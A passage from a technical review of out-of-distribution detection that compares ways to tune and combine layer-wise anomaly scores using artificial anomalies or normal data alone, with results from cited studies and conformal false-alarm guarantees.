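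Mondal and colleagues use the same kind of rule to choose the strength of the noise and of the FGSM change. A preference for easy anomalies could matter more here, because strong noise is easier to detect than weak noise and gives the search less information. Still, using one rule for all three kinds of artificial anomaly makes the comparison fairer than choosing the noise level by hand, which the researchers say is the usual practice.

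### Held-out classes against supplied anomalies

Mondal and colleagues compared held-out classes, used as artificial anomalies, with the real anomalies that OpenOOD supplies for tuning, and describe the results as generally comparable. For PLF on ImageNet-200, tuning with held-out classes instead of real anomalies raised the AUROC from 82.2% to 82.7% for near anomalies but lowered it from 93.2% to 90.0% for far anomalies.

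The other results follow a similar pattern. Five detectors and four sets of normal data give 20 comparisons for near anomalies and 20 for far ones. Held-out classes did better than the supplied anomalies in 12 of the near comparisons but only four of the far ones. On ImageNet and ImageNet-200 together, they did better in eight of the ten near comparisons and none of the ten far ones.

One would expect this if a detector learns to catch the kind of anomaly it was tuned on. Mondal and colleagues, however, argue that near anomalies are the hard cases, so a detector that can separate them from normal data should also catch far anomalies. The detectors caught most far anomalies, but fewer than they could have.

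The benchmark may explain part of the difference, because the tuning anomalies for both ImageNet sets come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far test collections.

The losses were small on average, about 0.1 points of AUROC for near anomalies and 0.9 for far ones. They were largest, up to 3.4 points, for PLF and VRA, the detectors with the most settings.

The method's main drawback is that it requires retraining. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks for CIFAR-10 (five values of M with ten random choices each), and the same calculation gives 80 for CIFAR-100. They report that each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation, but acknowledge that the method could be computationally demanding for language models or for networks that label every pixel of an image. All their networks were convolutional image classifiers. A hospital that bought a trained network without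 its training data couldn't use the method.

They also tested only detectors that work on one layer, so their results don't show how well held-out classes would tune the layer weights of a Mahalanobis detector, a task on which perturbed images gave uneven results.

### Anomalies made inside the network

Artificial anomalies don't have to be images. Two recent methods create them from activations or class outputs, which avoids retraining.

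Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a score called LogitGap. It sorts the class outputs from largest to smallest, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ …, and measures how far the largest lies above the average of the next few:

LogitGap(x) = z₁ − (z₂ + … + z_N)/(N − 1)

A large gap indicates a normal input, so the detector flags inputs with a small gap. The setting is N, the number of outputs to include. A small N leaves out useful information, while a large N includes classes unrelated to the image, which add mostly noise.

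To choose N, the researchers take at most 100 normal images and create artificial anomalies by interpolating between the images' features and adding random noise. They then pick the N at which the average of z₂ to z_N is highest for the artificial anomalies relative to normal images. The largest output doesn't affect this choice because it is the same for every N.

Suppose a typical normal image has outputs of 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0, and a typical artificial anomaly has 7, 4, 4, 0 and 0. With N = 2, the averages of the second through Nth outputs are 3 and 4, a difference of 1. With N = 3, they are 2 and 4, a difference of 2. Including more outputs reduces the difference, so the rule gives N = 3.

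Interpolating between the features of normal images imitates some anomalies reasonably well. Suppose a network's "cat" output is 10 for cats and 0 for dogs. Because the last layer is linear, features halfway between those of a cat and a dog give an output of 5, which is higher than the output for a normal dog. Real anomalies show a similar pattern. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the outputs of the classes it did not predict averaged −0.12 for normal images and 0.84 for images of house numbers.

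The choice of N mattered little. The main tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to assign ImageNet class names to photographs. With N fixed at 20% of the number of classes, LogitGap detected 24.8% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 25.1% when N was chosen using artificial anomalies and 21.2% for the softmax baseline. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the search chose an N of 20, the same as the fixed value. Liang, Hou and colleagues found stable results with N anywhere between 20% and 50% of the classes. Their artificial anomalies did no harm, but because N has so little effect, this is a weak test of whether they can replace real ones.

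Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, face a harder choice. Their score, FOLD, measures how sharply the energy function curves around an input's features. Since the last layer is linear, the curvature can be written as

S_FOLD(x) = Σ_c p_c ‖w_c‖² − ‖Σ_c p_c w_c‖²

where p_c is the probability of class c and w_c is the list of weights from the features to that class's output. This is the spread of the weight lists, averaged according to the class probabilities. It is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and grows when several classes share it.

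Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides the feature vector by its length raised to a power α, as Janiak and colleagues do for Mahalanobis scoring. The best α was near 1 on CIFAR-10 but around 0.2 on ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, with full normalisation (α = 1), the score could barely separate normal inputs from anomalies. A user therefore needs a way to choose α.

The automatic version, AUTOFOLD, makes an artificial anomaly by deleting the output for an image's true class. Suppose a dog image has outputs of 8 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 1 each for "cat" and "fox". The network gives "dog" a probability of 99.6%. Without "dog", the probabilities are 58% for "wolf" and 21% for each of the others, as if the image showed an animal that wasn't in the training data. AUTOFOLD selects the α that best separates the scores of normal images from the scores of the same images with the true class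 deleted, as measured by the AUROC averaged over classes.

Masking imitates a held-out class with almost no extra computation. Park and colleagues contrast it with leave-one-class-out training, which requires retraining the network for every class. They trace that method to Vyas and colleagues (2018).

The artificial anomalies imitated real ones well enough on some data. The table compares FOLD's AUROC (in per cent) with a fixed α and with the α that AUTOFOLD selected.

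| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLD, fixed α | 92.5 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| AUTOFOLD | 92.5 | 79.8 | 88.4 | 84.4 |
| FOLD with ReAct, fixed α | 92.3 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| AUTOFOLD with ReAct | 92.3 | 79.4 | 89.0 | 83.9 |

Park and colleagues describe the automatic choice as close to the best possible, and give CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 as examples. It fell short of the best by about two points on CIFAR-100 and about four on ImageNet with ReAct.

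One possible reason is that a masked copy has the same feature vector as the original, so the vector's length is also the same. α controls how much this length affects the score. Real anomalies often differ from normal images in length, but the masked copies contain no information about that difference.

Neither masking nor the interpolated features in LogitGap could tune layer weights. Masking happens after all the layers have produced their activations, so a normal image and its masked copy have identical layer scores. LogitGap's interpolated features exist only at the end of the network. An artificial anomaly can help tune only the parts of a detector that come after the point where it was made. Noise, perturbed images and photographs from held-out classes enter at the input and pass through every layer, so this limit does not apply to them.

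### Matching the layers that real anomalies disturb

For layer weights, it is possible to work out what a good artificial anomaly needs. Suppose the layer scores are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Real anomalies raise the average score at layer ℓ by δ_ℓ, and artificial ones raise it by a_ℓ. Weights fitted on the artificial anomalies are then proportional to a_ℓ. With these weights, the average combined score of real anomalies lies above that of normal inputs by

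d = Σ_ℓ a_ℓ δ_ℓ / √(Σ_ℓ a_ℓ²)

standard deviations. Doubling every a_ℓ leaves d unchanged, so the artificial anomalies need not be as extreme as the real ones. They only need to disturb the layers in the same proportions.

Suppose real anomalies raise the scores of two layers by 3 and 1. The formula gives these detection rates at 5% false alarms.

| Tuning anomalies | Increase at the two layers | Real anomalies caught |
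|---|---|---|
| Real | 3 and 1 | 94% |
| Artificial, same proportions | 6 and 2 | 94% |
| None (equal weights) | – | 88% |
| Artificial, mostly second layer | 1 and 3 | 60% |
| Artificial, only second layer | 0 and 3 | 26% |

Tuning on artificial anomalies that are a poor substitute for real ones can therefore be much worse than using equal weights. In practice, very strong artificial anomalies can also cause problems even in the right proportions, because many weightings separate them perfectly and fitting to them doesn't identify the best one.

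Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that this explains their results. When they measured the AUROC at each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, early blocks often beat the final one for LSUN scenes, Tiny ImageNet, and images altered by DeepFool, another adversarial method, but they don't list house numbers among the examples. This pattern fits the detection rates for CIFAR-10, where tuning on perturbed images worked well for LSUN and Tiny ImageNet with both networks but badly for house numbers with the ResNet.

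Fine detail may explain the resemblance. Lee and colleagues shrank the LSUN and Tiny ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, which can leave unusual fine detail. FGSM also changes fine detail, and early layers are well placed to respond to it. House numbers, by contrast, differ from CIFAR-10 photographs mainly in subject matter.

This explanation only partly matches the results. Perturbed images worked almost as well as house numbers for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, but they worked badly for LSUN with the CIFAR-100 ResNet. The measurements by block also cover DeepFool rather than FGSM, and the paper doesn't compare the layer weights fitted on real and perturbed images. That comparison would test the explanation directly, because the two sets of weights should differ most where the detection rate fell.

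If the explanation is right, tuning layer weights on held-out classes would introduce its own bias. These classes share the lighting, resolution and image processing of the normal data, so they would probably stand out mainly at later layers, where the network represents whole objects. A logistic regression would then give early layers little weight, and the detector might miss corrupted files or images from an unfamiliar camera. Tuning on noise would tend to shift weight toward the early layers instead.

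Tuning on a mix of several kinds of artificial anomalies could reduce this risk. If half of the tuning anomalies stand out at the first layer and the other half stand out just as much at the second, tuning gives the two layers equal weights, as with the type A and type B anomalies. Equal weights catch 88% of the real anomalies in the table above. Lee et al. and Mondal et al. tuned on one kind at a time, so their results don't show whether a mix would work as well on a real network.

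## Can layer scores be combined using normal data alone?

A detector can combine its layer scores without anomalous examples, and in several tests such combinations did better than the last layer alone. Every rule for combining the scores has to assume something about which layers future anomalies will stand out at, because normal data can't be used to determine this.

### Equal weights and the scale of the scores

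The simplest rule is to use only the last layer's score. The next simplest is to add the scores from all layers with equal weight, as Hsu and colleagues did for their Mahalanobis baseline. A plain sum works poorly if the scores have very different ranges.

Suppose a detector adds the scores from two layers. Normal inputs average about 10 at layer A, with a standard deviation of 2, and about 1,000 at layer B, with a standard deviation of 200. An anomaly that scores 20 at A, five standard deviations above average, and 1,000 at B has a sum of 1,020. A normal input that scores 10 at A and 1,200 at B, only one standard deviation above average, has a sum of 1,210. The detector wrongly ranks the normal input as more anomalous because ordinary variation at B is much larger than the anomaly's deviation at A.

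Standardising each layer's scores on normal data solves this problem. Subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, s_ℓ, gives the anomaly a score of 5 + 0 = 5 and the normal input 0 + 1 = 1. Anthony and Kamnitsas did this within each branch of their network, using the training data for both statistics. Normal inputs held out from training are a safer choice, because the class means and covariances fit the training inputs more closely than new ones, so new normal inputs tend to score higher.

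Even equal weights imply an assumption about the anomalies. If the scores are independent and bell-shaped, the best weight for each score is the average increase that anomalies cause in it divided by its variance, so each weighting rule is ideal for one kind of anomaly.

| Rule | Weight on the original score | Ideal if anomalies raise each layer's score by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | An amount proportional to its variance |
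| Standardised sum | 1/s_ℓ | The same number of standard deviations |
| Inverse-variance sum | 1/s_ℓ² | The same amount |

The plain sum therefore gives more weight to layers whose scores vary widely. In the earlier example, a layer with 64 Gaussian features and one with 512 have scores with standard deviations of about 11 and 32. If anomalies raise the small layer's score by three standard deviations and the large layer's by one, the plain sum catches 62% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the increases are swapped, it catches 94%. The standardised sum catches 88% in both cases. Weights fitted to the right anomalies would catch 94% each time, but the standardised sum's result doesn't depend on which of the two layers the anomalies disturb more.

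Standardising doesn't correct for redundant layers. Each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so neighbouring scores often rise and fall together. If three of four layers have almost identical scores, the sum gives their shared information three times the weight of the fourth layer. Choosing which layers to include is therefore a way of choosing weights. The standard deviation is also a crude measure of spread for skewed scores. Some methods avoid it by converting each score to a p-value, the share of normal inputs that score at least as high.

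### The last layer under gradual changes

An early study shows that the last layer can be an unreliable default. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested three detectors and, like Hsu and colleagues, did not tune them on anomalies. The anomalies had the same class labels as the normal data but differed in one attribute, which changed step by step.

One network was trained to classify faces by gender using only 26-year-olds, so younger faces were anomalous. Another was trained on book reviews from 2005 to classify whether they were positive. The third predicted a patient's gender from hand X-rays of normal brightness. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for one strong shift of each kind.

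| Anomalies | Top softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of one-year-olds | 80.7 | 90.7 | 51.2 |
| Book reviews from 2014 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 76.8 |
| X-rays at 0.2 times normal brightness | 71.7 | 89.1 | 93.7 |

The Mahalanobis score did best on the reviews and the X-rays but was close to chance on the faces. In the last hidden layer, the features of younger faces moved between the male and female clusters, which lowered the network's confidence but left the faces close to normal data. The features of later reviews moved away from both the normal data and the boundary between the classes. The network was therefore more confident about these reviews, and they ranked as more normal than the 2005 reviews by softmax probability.

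Park, Hong and colleagues then trained the networks to keep the class means further apart. The Mahalanobis AUROC for one-year-olds rose to 90.3%, which suggests that the features had caused the failure, not the distance formula. Because they had designed this change for the last hidden layer, they used only that layer in their main comparison and tested a version that combines all layers as an extra. Adding layers could help with the faces only if another layer separates them from normal data better than the last one does.

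### Choosing a step size from normal images

Lee and colleagues' detector also needs a step size ε for nudging each input before scoring it. Hsu and colleagues choose it with normal validation images alone. In terms of an anomaly score, their rule is

ε* = the ε that minimises Σ_i S(x̂_i), over normal validation images i

where x̂_i is image i after a nudge of size ε. They try 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08.

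The rule doesn't always select the largest step, because a nudge that is too large overshoots the minimum. Suppose the normal images have an average anomaly score of 100 before nudging, and the six step sizes change this to 86, 74, 55, 40, 100 and 580. The rule then selects the fourth step size, 0.02, because it gives the lowest average. As the grid is coarse, the true minimum may lie between two step sizes, and Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the selected step if it overshoots.

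This is a tuning rule because it selects a setting by measuring its effect on data. It needs no anomalies or class labels, and unlike the original ODIN procedure, it produces one step size for all anomalies.

The rule works only if nudging changes the scores of normal images more than those of anomalies, as Liang and colleagues usually found. Suppose the step of 0.02 lowers the average normal score from 100 to 40, and the average anomaly score was 120 beforehand. If the anomaly score falls to 90, the gap widens from 20 to 50. If it falls to 30, the ranking reverses. The rule would select 0.02 in both cases, because the scores of the normal validation images would be the same. It also always selects some nudging, since zero isn't among the six sizes.

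The same idea doesn't work for layer weights. If the weights must add up to one, minimizing the average score on normal data puts all the weight on the layer with the smallest scores. In the example with layers A and B, this would be A, simply because its scores are around 10 rather than 1,000.

### Treating the layer scores as a new data point

Normal data contain information about the correlation between layer scores, as well as each score's mean and spread. Suppose two standardised layer scores have a correlation of 0.9. An input that scores 1.5 at one layer and −1.5 at the other looks ordinary if the scores are added, because their sum is zero. Neither score is unusual by itself, but the combination is, because the two scores normally rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is 45 for (1.5, −1.5), compared with 2.4 for (1.5, 1.5).

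*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin et al., 2023) uses this idea to combine layer scores. It treats the list of an input's layer scores as a new data point and checks whether that list resembles the lists for normal inputs. The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the activations of every layer for the new input and for the training inputs.
2. Compute a score for each layer and each class. With 12 layers and 10 classes, this gives 120 scores per input.
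3. For each class, compare the new input's 12 scores with those of the training inputs in that class, using an anomaly detector fitted to the training inputs' scores. This gives ten values, of which the smallest is the final anomaly score.
4. Flag the input if the final score exceeds a threshold.

If A_c is the anomaly detector for class c and S_ℓ,c is the score for layer ℓ and class c, the result is

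S(x) = min_c A_c(S_1,c(x), …, S_L,c(x))

One choice for A_c is an isolation forest, a collection of trees that divide the data at random. Each tree repeatedly picks a layer and a cut-off between the lowest and highest scores at that layer, then separates the points on either side. Suppose most training inputs in a class score between 12 and 16 at some layer, and none scores above 20. If a new input scores 25, a cut at 18 leaves it with only the few training inputs above 18, and one or two more cuts may isolate it. An input that scores 14 stays in a large group for much longer. The forest gives a high anomaly score to inputs that take few cuts to isolate on average.

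The scale of each layer's scores doesn't affect an isolation forest, because multiplying all of one layer's scores by 100 also multiplies that layer's cut-offs by 100 and leaves the groups unchanged. The forest also treats unusually low scores as suspicious, which may help with the single-colour images that the Mahalanobis score often accepts. However, it can't distinguish between scores above a layer's training maximum, so if that maximum is below 25, scores of 25 and 250 count as equally unusual.

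Another choice for A_c is a data depth, which measures how central a new point is among the training points. It projects the points onto many random directions, finds the share of training points on the less populated side of the new point in each direction, and averages these shares. If 240 of 500 training points lie below the new point in one direction and 260 lie above it, the share is 48%. For a point at the edge of the data, it is close to zero.

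### Results for text classifiers

Darrin and colleagues tested the method on about 180 pairs of text datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. In each pair, a classifier was trained on one dataset, and texts from the other served as anomalies. The tasks included classifying sentiment, news topics and banking questions, and had between 2 and 150 classes. The classifiers were transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa.

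The researchers tried the Mahalanobis distance, data depth and cosine similarity as layer scores. Cosine similarity measures how closely an input's activations point in the same direction as those of the most similar training input. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. The last row shows the best single layer for each test, and finding that layer requires the test anomalies.

| Way of combining layers | Mahalanobis scores | Cosine scores | Data-depth scores |
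|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92 | 92 | 66 |
| Mean of all layers | 74 | 93 | 84 |
| Median of all layers | 75 | 92 | 82 |
| Isolation forest | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Data depth | 81 | 99 | 82 |
| Best single layer | 95 | 97 | 90 |

With Mahalanobis scores, taking the plain mean across layers did much worse than using the last layer alone. Differences in scale between layers probably explain some of this, since cosine and data-depth scores have the same limits at every layer, and averaging them didn't reduce the AUROC. But a single layer with very large scores can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect the median much less than the mean, and the median did almost as badly. Darrin and colleagues also estimated a separate covariance matrix for each class, which is difficult when classes are small.

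The isolation forest did better than the last layer with all three kinds of score. For Mahalanobis scores, the fairest comparison is on the English pairs, because the French and German results don't include the last layer. On those pairs, the isolation forest reached 95%, the last layer 92% and the mean 77%.

Combining cosine scores using data depth reached 99%, above the 97% for the best single layer. A combination can do better because it can use different information from several layers. But the same data-depth method reached only 81% with Mahalanobis scores, well below the last layer alone. Darrin and colleagues identified the best pairing from its benchmark results, so they used anomalies to choose the method, though not to fit it. The isolation forest is a safer choice for someone without anomalies because it worked fairly well with every kind of score.

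The cosine version has to exclude each training input from the search for its own most similar neighbour. Otherwise every training input would match itself perfectly at every layer, and the reference lists would all be identical.

Class labels also matter. When Darrin and colleagues put the scores for all layers and classes into one long list, the isolation forest's AUROC with Mahalanobis scores fell from 94% to 75%, though data-depth scores did slightly better this way. The isolation forest takes only about a millisecond per input, but the Mahalanobis version has to store covariance matrices for every layer.

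### Does combining layers help with images?

Darrin and colleagues say that earlier work in computer vision, unlike theirs, found no significant benefit from combining layers. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR images and tested it. Its last layer was usually the best, so combining layers brought no advantage.

Their description doesn't fit all of the earlier work. Combining layers clearly helped Lee and colleagues detect house numbers, although they fitted the weights on house numbers. It also helped Anthony and Kamnitsas on chest X-rays, even with equal weights. The benefit seems to depend more on the network and the anomalies than on whether the inputs are text or images.

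Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger's *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (September 2026) supports this view. They fitted weights for a Mahalanobis ensemble over the four main blocks of a ResNet, using one anomaly dataset at a time, then tested each set of weights on all the anomaly datasets for the same task. The weights favoured early blocks for microscope images of tissue, middle blocks for video frames from keyhole surgery and late blocks for ImageNet photographs. Even for ImageNet, tuning on SSB-Hard gave different weights from tuning on NINCO, although both contain near anomalies.

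### One model for several layers

Krumpl and colleagues' own method, PRISM, joins the features of several layers into one long list and fits a single model to it, using normal data alone. It doesn't compute a separate score for each layer.

First, it average-pools each layer's activations and scales the resulting vector to length 1, so no layer can dominate just by having larger activations. A ResNet-18 has four blocks with 64, 128, 256 and 512 features, so the combined list z has 960 numbers.

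Next, principal component analysis finds the 512 directions in which z varies most among normal inputs. Let μ be the average list and W the matrix of these directions. PRISM splits an input's deviation from the average into a part u that lies along the directions and a residual r that doesn't:

u = Wᵀ(z − μ), r = (z − μ) − Wu

The two parts give two scores. The first, S_proj, is the squared Mahalanobis distance from u to the nearest class mean. The second is the squared length of the residual, S_res = ‖r‖². An input with a large residual has a combination of features that is rare in normal data. The final anomaly score is their product:

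S(x) = S_proj(x) · S_res(x)

Suppose a typical normal input has a distance of 500 and a residual of 0.02, so its score is their product, 10. Tripling either number raises the score to 30. The scale of the two numbers doesn't affect the ranking, because multiplying every residual by 100 would multiply every score by 100.

The product avoids a weight that someone would have to tune, but it still assumes equal weights, because its logarithm is log S_proj + log S_res. An anomaly with a distance of 2,000 and a residual of 0.004 scores 8, less than the normal input, even though the anomaly's distance is four times as large.

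### PRISM against the tuned ensemble

Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other detectors on natural, medical and industrial images. The industrial images show foods such as almonds and wheat. One of the other detectors was the Mahalanobis ensemble, with layer weights tuned on the anomalies that each benchmark supplies for this purpose. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. Its last row gives equal weight to the three types of image.

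| Normal data | Mahalanobis++, last layer | Tuned ensemble | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet | 89.9 | 54.4 | 90.0 |
| Microscope images of tissue | 80.7 | 96.9 | 92.0 |
| Keyhole surgery | 71.7 | 98.5 | 92.6 |
| Brain scans | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Industrial images, average of four tasks | 96.1 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Overall average | 89.1 | 89.0 | 93.9 |

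PRISM had the highest overall average of all the detectors, but the ensemble did much better on the tissue and surgical images. On the surgical images, the ensemble misranked 1.5% of pairs of normal and anomalous images, while PRISM misranked 7.4%. A hospital with representative examples of anomalies would therefore have had good reason to tune its detector.

The ensemble's AUROC of 54.4% on ImageNet probably reflects a problem with how this ensemble was tuned or implemented, rather than a general limit of tuning. The plain Mahalanobis score from the last hidden layer reached 89.8% with the same network, and the ensemble could have come close to that by giving the other layers no weight. In Krumpl and colleagues' own test, the weights for ImageNet favoured late blocks. If the ensemble's ImageNet result were 89.8%, its overall average would be about 93.0%, one point below PRISM.

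PRISM's advantage also depends on the kind of anomaly. Krumpl and colleagues added "extreme" anomalies to the natural and medical benchmarks, such as handwritten digits for ImageNet, and gave near, far and extreme anomalies equal weight. PRISM detected the extreme ones almost perfectly but did worse on many near anomalies. With ImageNet as the normal data, it reached 68.8% on SSB-Hard, compared with 75.4% for Mahalanobis++. With CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as anomalous, it reached 70.6%, while even the top softmax probability reached 78.5%. Early layers respond to texture and colour, which near anomalies share with normal images, so including these layers may dilute the signal from later ones.

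GRAM, another method that uses several layers without real anomalies, was less consistent. It measures how far the correlations between features at each layer differ from those in normal data. It had the best average on the industrial images with a ResNet-18, at 97.6%, but scored only 36.5% on the surgical images, well below chance.

Krumpl and colleagues also changed PRISM one part at a time. The next table shows the average AUROC (%) on ImageNet and the medical and industrial images, excluding the CIFAR tests.

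| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++, last layer | 88.4 |
| Mahalanobis++, equal weights for several layers | 90.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the joined features | 92.8 |
| PRISM without scaling each layer to length 1 | 87.9 |
| PRISM with a standardised sum instead of the product | 93.2 |
| PRISM | 93.5 |

Weighting the layer scores equally improved on the last layer alone by 1.7 points, and joining the features added another 2.7. A joint model can use relationships between features at different layers, which a sum of separate scores can't. Splitting off the residual added less than a point. Without scaling, PRISM did worse than the last layer alone, so differences in scale can cancel the whole benefit of using more layers.

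The two parts of the score were useful on different datasets. On the medical images, the residual alone reached 95.7%, compared with 94.9% for the product. On ImageNet, the residual alone reached 76.4%, while the Mahalanobis part alone matched the product at 89.9%. A user with only normal data couldn't have known which part to prefer, but the product was close to the better one in both cases.

### Choices that normal data don't settle

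None of these methods learns everything from normal data. The table lists what the researchers chose themselves and how anomalies may have influenced those choices.

| Method | Fitted on normal data | Chosen by the researchers | Influence of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised sum | Mean and spread of each score | Which layers to include | None, if the choice comes before any test |
| Hsu and colleagues' rule | Step size | The six sizes; ODIN's temperature of 1,000 | Indirect, through Liang and colleagues' tests |
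| Darrin and colleagues' method | Detector for the lists of layer scores | Kind of layer score; kind of detector | The best pairing comes from benchmark results |
| PRISM | Directions, class means and covariance | Layers; 512 directions; product rule | Test results supported the product rule |

Some of these choices matter much more than others. Krumpl and colleagues kept the product rule partly because it did best on the test anomalies, but the alternative was only 0.2 points worse. The number of directions also made little difference: averages ranged from 93.0% to 93.5% across 128, 256, 512 and 768 directions. They used the same settings for every dataset, so they had less room to fit one kind of anomaly than if they had chosen new settings for each test.

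In Darrin and colleagues' tests, the choice of method had a much larger effect. Changing the layer score from cosine similarity to Mahalanobis distance lowered the data-depth method's AUROC from 99% to 81%. The isolation forest's AUROC stayed between 89% and 94% with all three scores, so it would have been a much safer choice for a user who couldn't test the pairings on anomalies.

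## What can be guaranteed or checked without anomalies?

Normal data are enough to guarantee a detector's false-alarm rate, even if the detector is poor, but not its detection rate, which depends on the scores it gives anomalies.

### Turning a score into a p-value

A conformal p-value shows how a new input's score ranks among the scores of normal inputs held out from training. For a new input x and n held-out inputs x₁, …, x_n, it is

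p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs with S(x_i) ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as x, then p = 4/1,000 = 0.004. The detector flags x if p ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate the user will accept.

The guarantee assumes that a new normal input is exchangeable with the n held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. With n = 999, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50, where p ≤ 0.05.

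For continuous scores, *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the exact range of the false-alarm probability as ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) to α, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 30 held-out inputs and α = 5%, the range is 3.2% to 5%. With 18 or fewer, p can't be as low as 0.05, so the detector never flags anything.

This argument doesn't depend on what the score measures, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the guarantee as largely independent of the scoring model. The guarantee holds even if layer weights were fitted to the wrong anomalies, as long as the held-out inputs weren't used in the fitting. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which creates artificial outliers, also sets its threshold on normal data.

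But the guarantee also holds for a useless score. If S(x) is a random number that has nothing to do with x, the detector flags 5% of normal inputs and 5% of anomalies.

Exchangeability can also fail after deployment. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, normal scans may start to score higher and cause more false alarms. The hospital would notice the extra alarms but couldn't tell from the p-values alone whether normal scans had changed or anomalies had become more common.

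### What the 5% refers to

The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets a user might draw. The true false-alarm rate for any one set may be higher or lower. It follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 999 held-out inputs and 2.2 points for 99. With 99 inputs, about one set in ten gives a true rate above 8%.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the p-values so that the guarantee holds with high probability for the calibration set actually drawn. In the paper's simulations, the adjusted p-values detected fewer outliers on average than the unadjusted ones.

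A 5% false-alarm rate can also mean that most alarms are false. If ten of 1,000 scans are anomalous, the detector would wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 normal scans. Even if it caught all ten anomalies, about five in six alarms would be false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once, can limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. Bates and colleagues apply it to the p-values of a whole batch of inputs, and *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) starts from the same approach. The procedure can also combine several p-values for a single input.

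### One p-value for each layer

Conformal p-values put all layer scores on the same scale, as standardising does. They also make it possible to combine unrelated scores, such as a Mahalanobis distance and an energy score. But flagging an input whenever any of five independent layers has p ≤ 0.05 would raise the false-alarm rate to 22.6%. Anthony and Kamnitsas's separate branch detectors have the same problem.

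Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use stricter cut-offs. Their method has four steps.

1. Compute K scores for the new input and for every held-out normal input.
2. Convert each of the new input's scores to a conformal p-value.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍K₎.
4. Flag the input if, for at least one i,

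p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

With C = 1, this is the original Benjamini–Hochberg rule, whose guarantee was proved for independent tests. Layer scores aren't independent, because they all come from the same input. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 2.28 for five layers, makes the rule valid under any dependence. The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky held-out set.

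Suppose five layers give p-values of 0.004, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and α is 5%.

| Sorted p-value | Cut-off with C = 1 | Corrected for dependence | Also with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.0044 | 0.0022 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0088 | 0.0044 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.0131 | 0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.0175 | 0.0088 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0219 | 0.0109 |

The original rule flags the input because 0.004 is below 0.01. Averaging the p-values would miss it, since their mean is 0.44 and normal inputs average about 0.5. A standardised sum would also miss it, since about 18% of normal inputs have a sum at least as high if the scores are independent and bell-shaped.

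After the correction for dependence, the input is still flagged as anomalous, but only narrowly, and with ε = 1 it is not flagged. The Bonferroni correction is simpler. It flags an input if any p-value is at most α/K, and it is valid under any dependence without needing the sum. With the same allowance of ε = 1, its cut-off is 0.005, so it would flag this input. The Bonferroni correction is more sensitive to an anomaly that stands out at one layer, while the later cut-offs of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule help when several layers are moderately unusual.

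### How much normal data the guarantee needs

Magesh and colleagues prove that if the held-out set is large enough, the false-alarm rate for that particular set is at most α with probability 1 − δ. Their condition is that, for every combination of K scores and K cut-offs, the true share of normal inputs below each cut-off is at most 1 + ε times its expected value.

For five layers, α = 5%, δ = 10% and ε = 1, their condition requires about 5,000 held-out normal inputs. A smaller ε gives less strict cut-offs but requires more data. Flagging the input in the example would require an ε of at most about 0.09, and therefore over 200,000 held-out inputs. The Bonferroni version with ε = 1 would flag it with about 1,400 held-out inputs.

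Magesh and colleagues held out 5,000 training images in their experiments and combined up to 11 scores. For 11 scores at a 10% false-alarm rate, with ε = 1 and δ = 10%, the theorem would require more than 10,000 images. Also, if the networks had already been trained on the held-out images, those images aren't strictly exchangeable with new ones. The measured false-alarm rates still stayed within the bound in every setting they plotted. The bound was close to the measured rate for one network and quite loose for another.

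### Comparison with single scores and a vote

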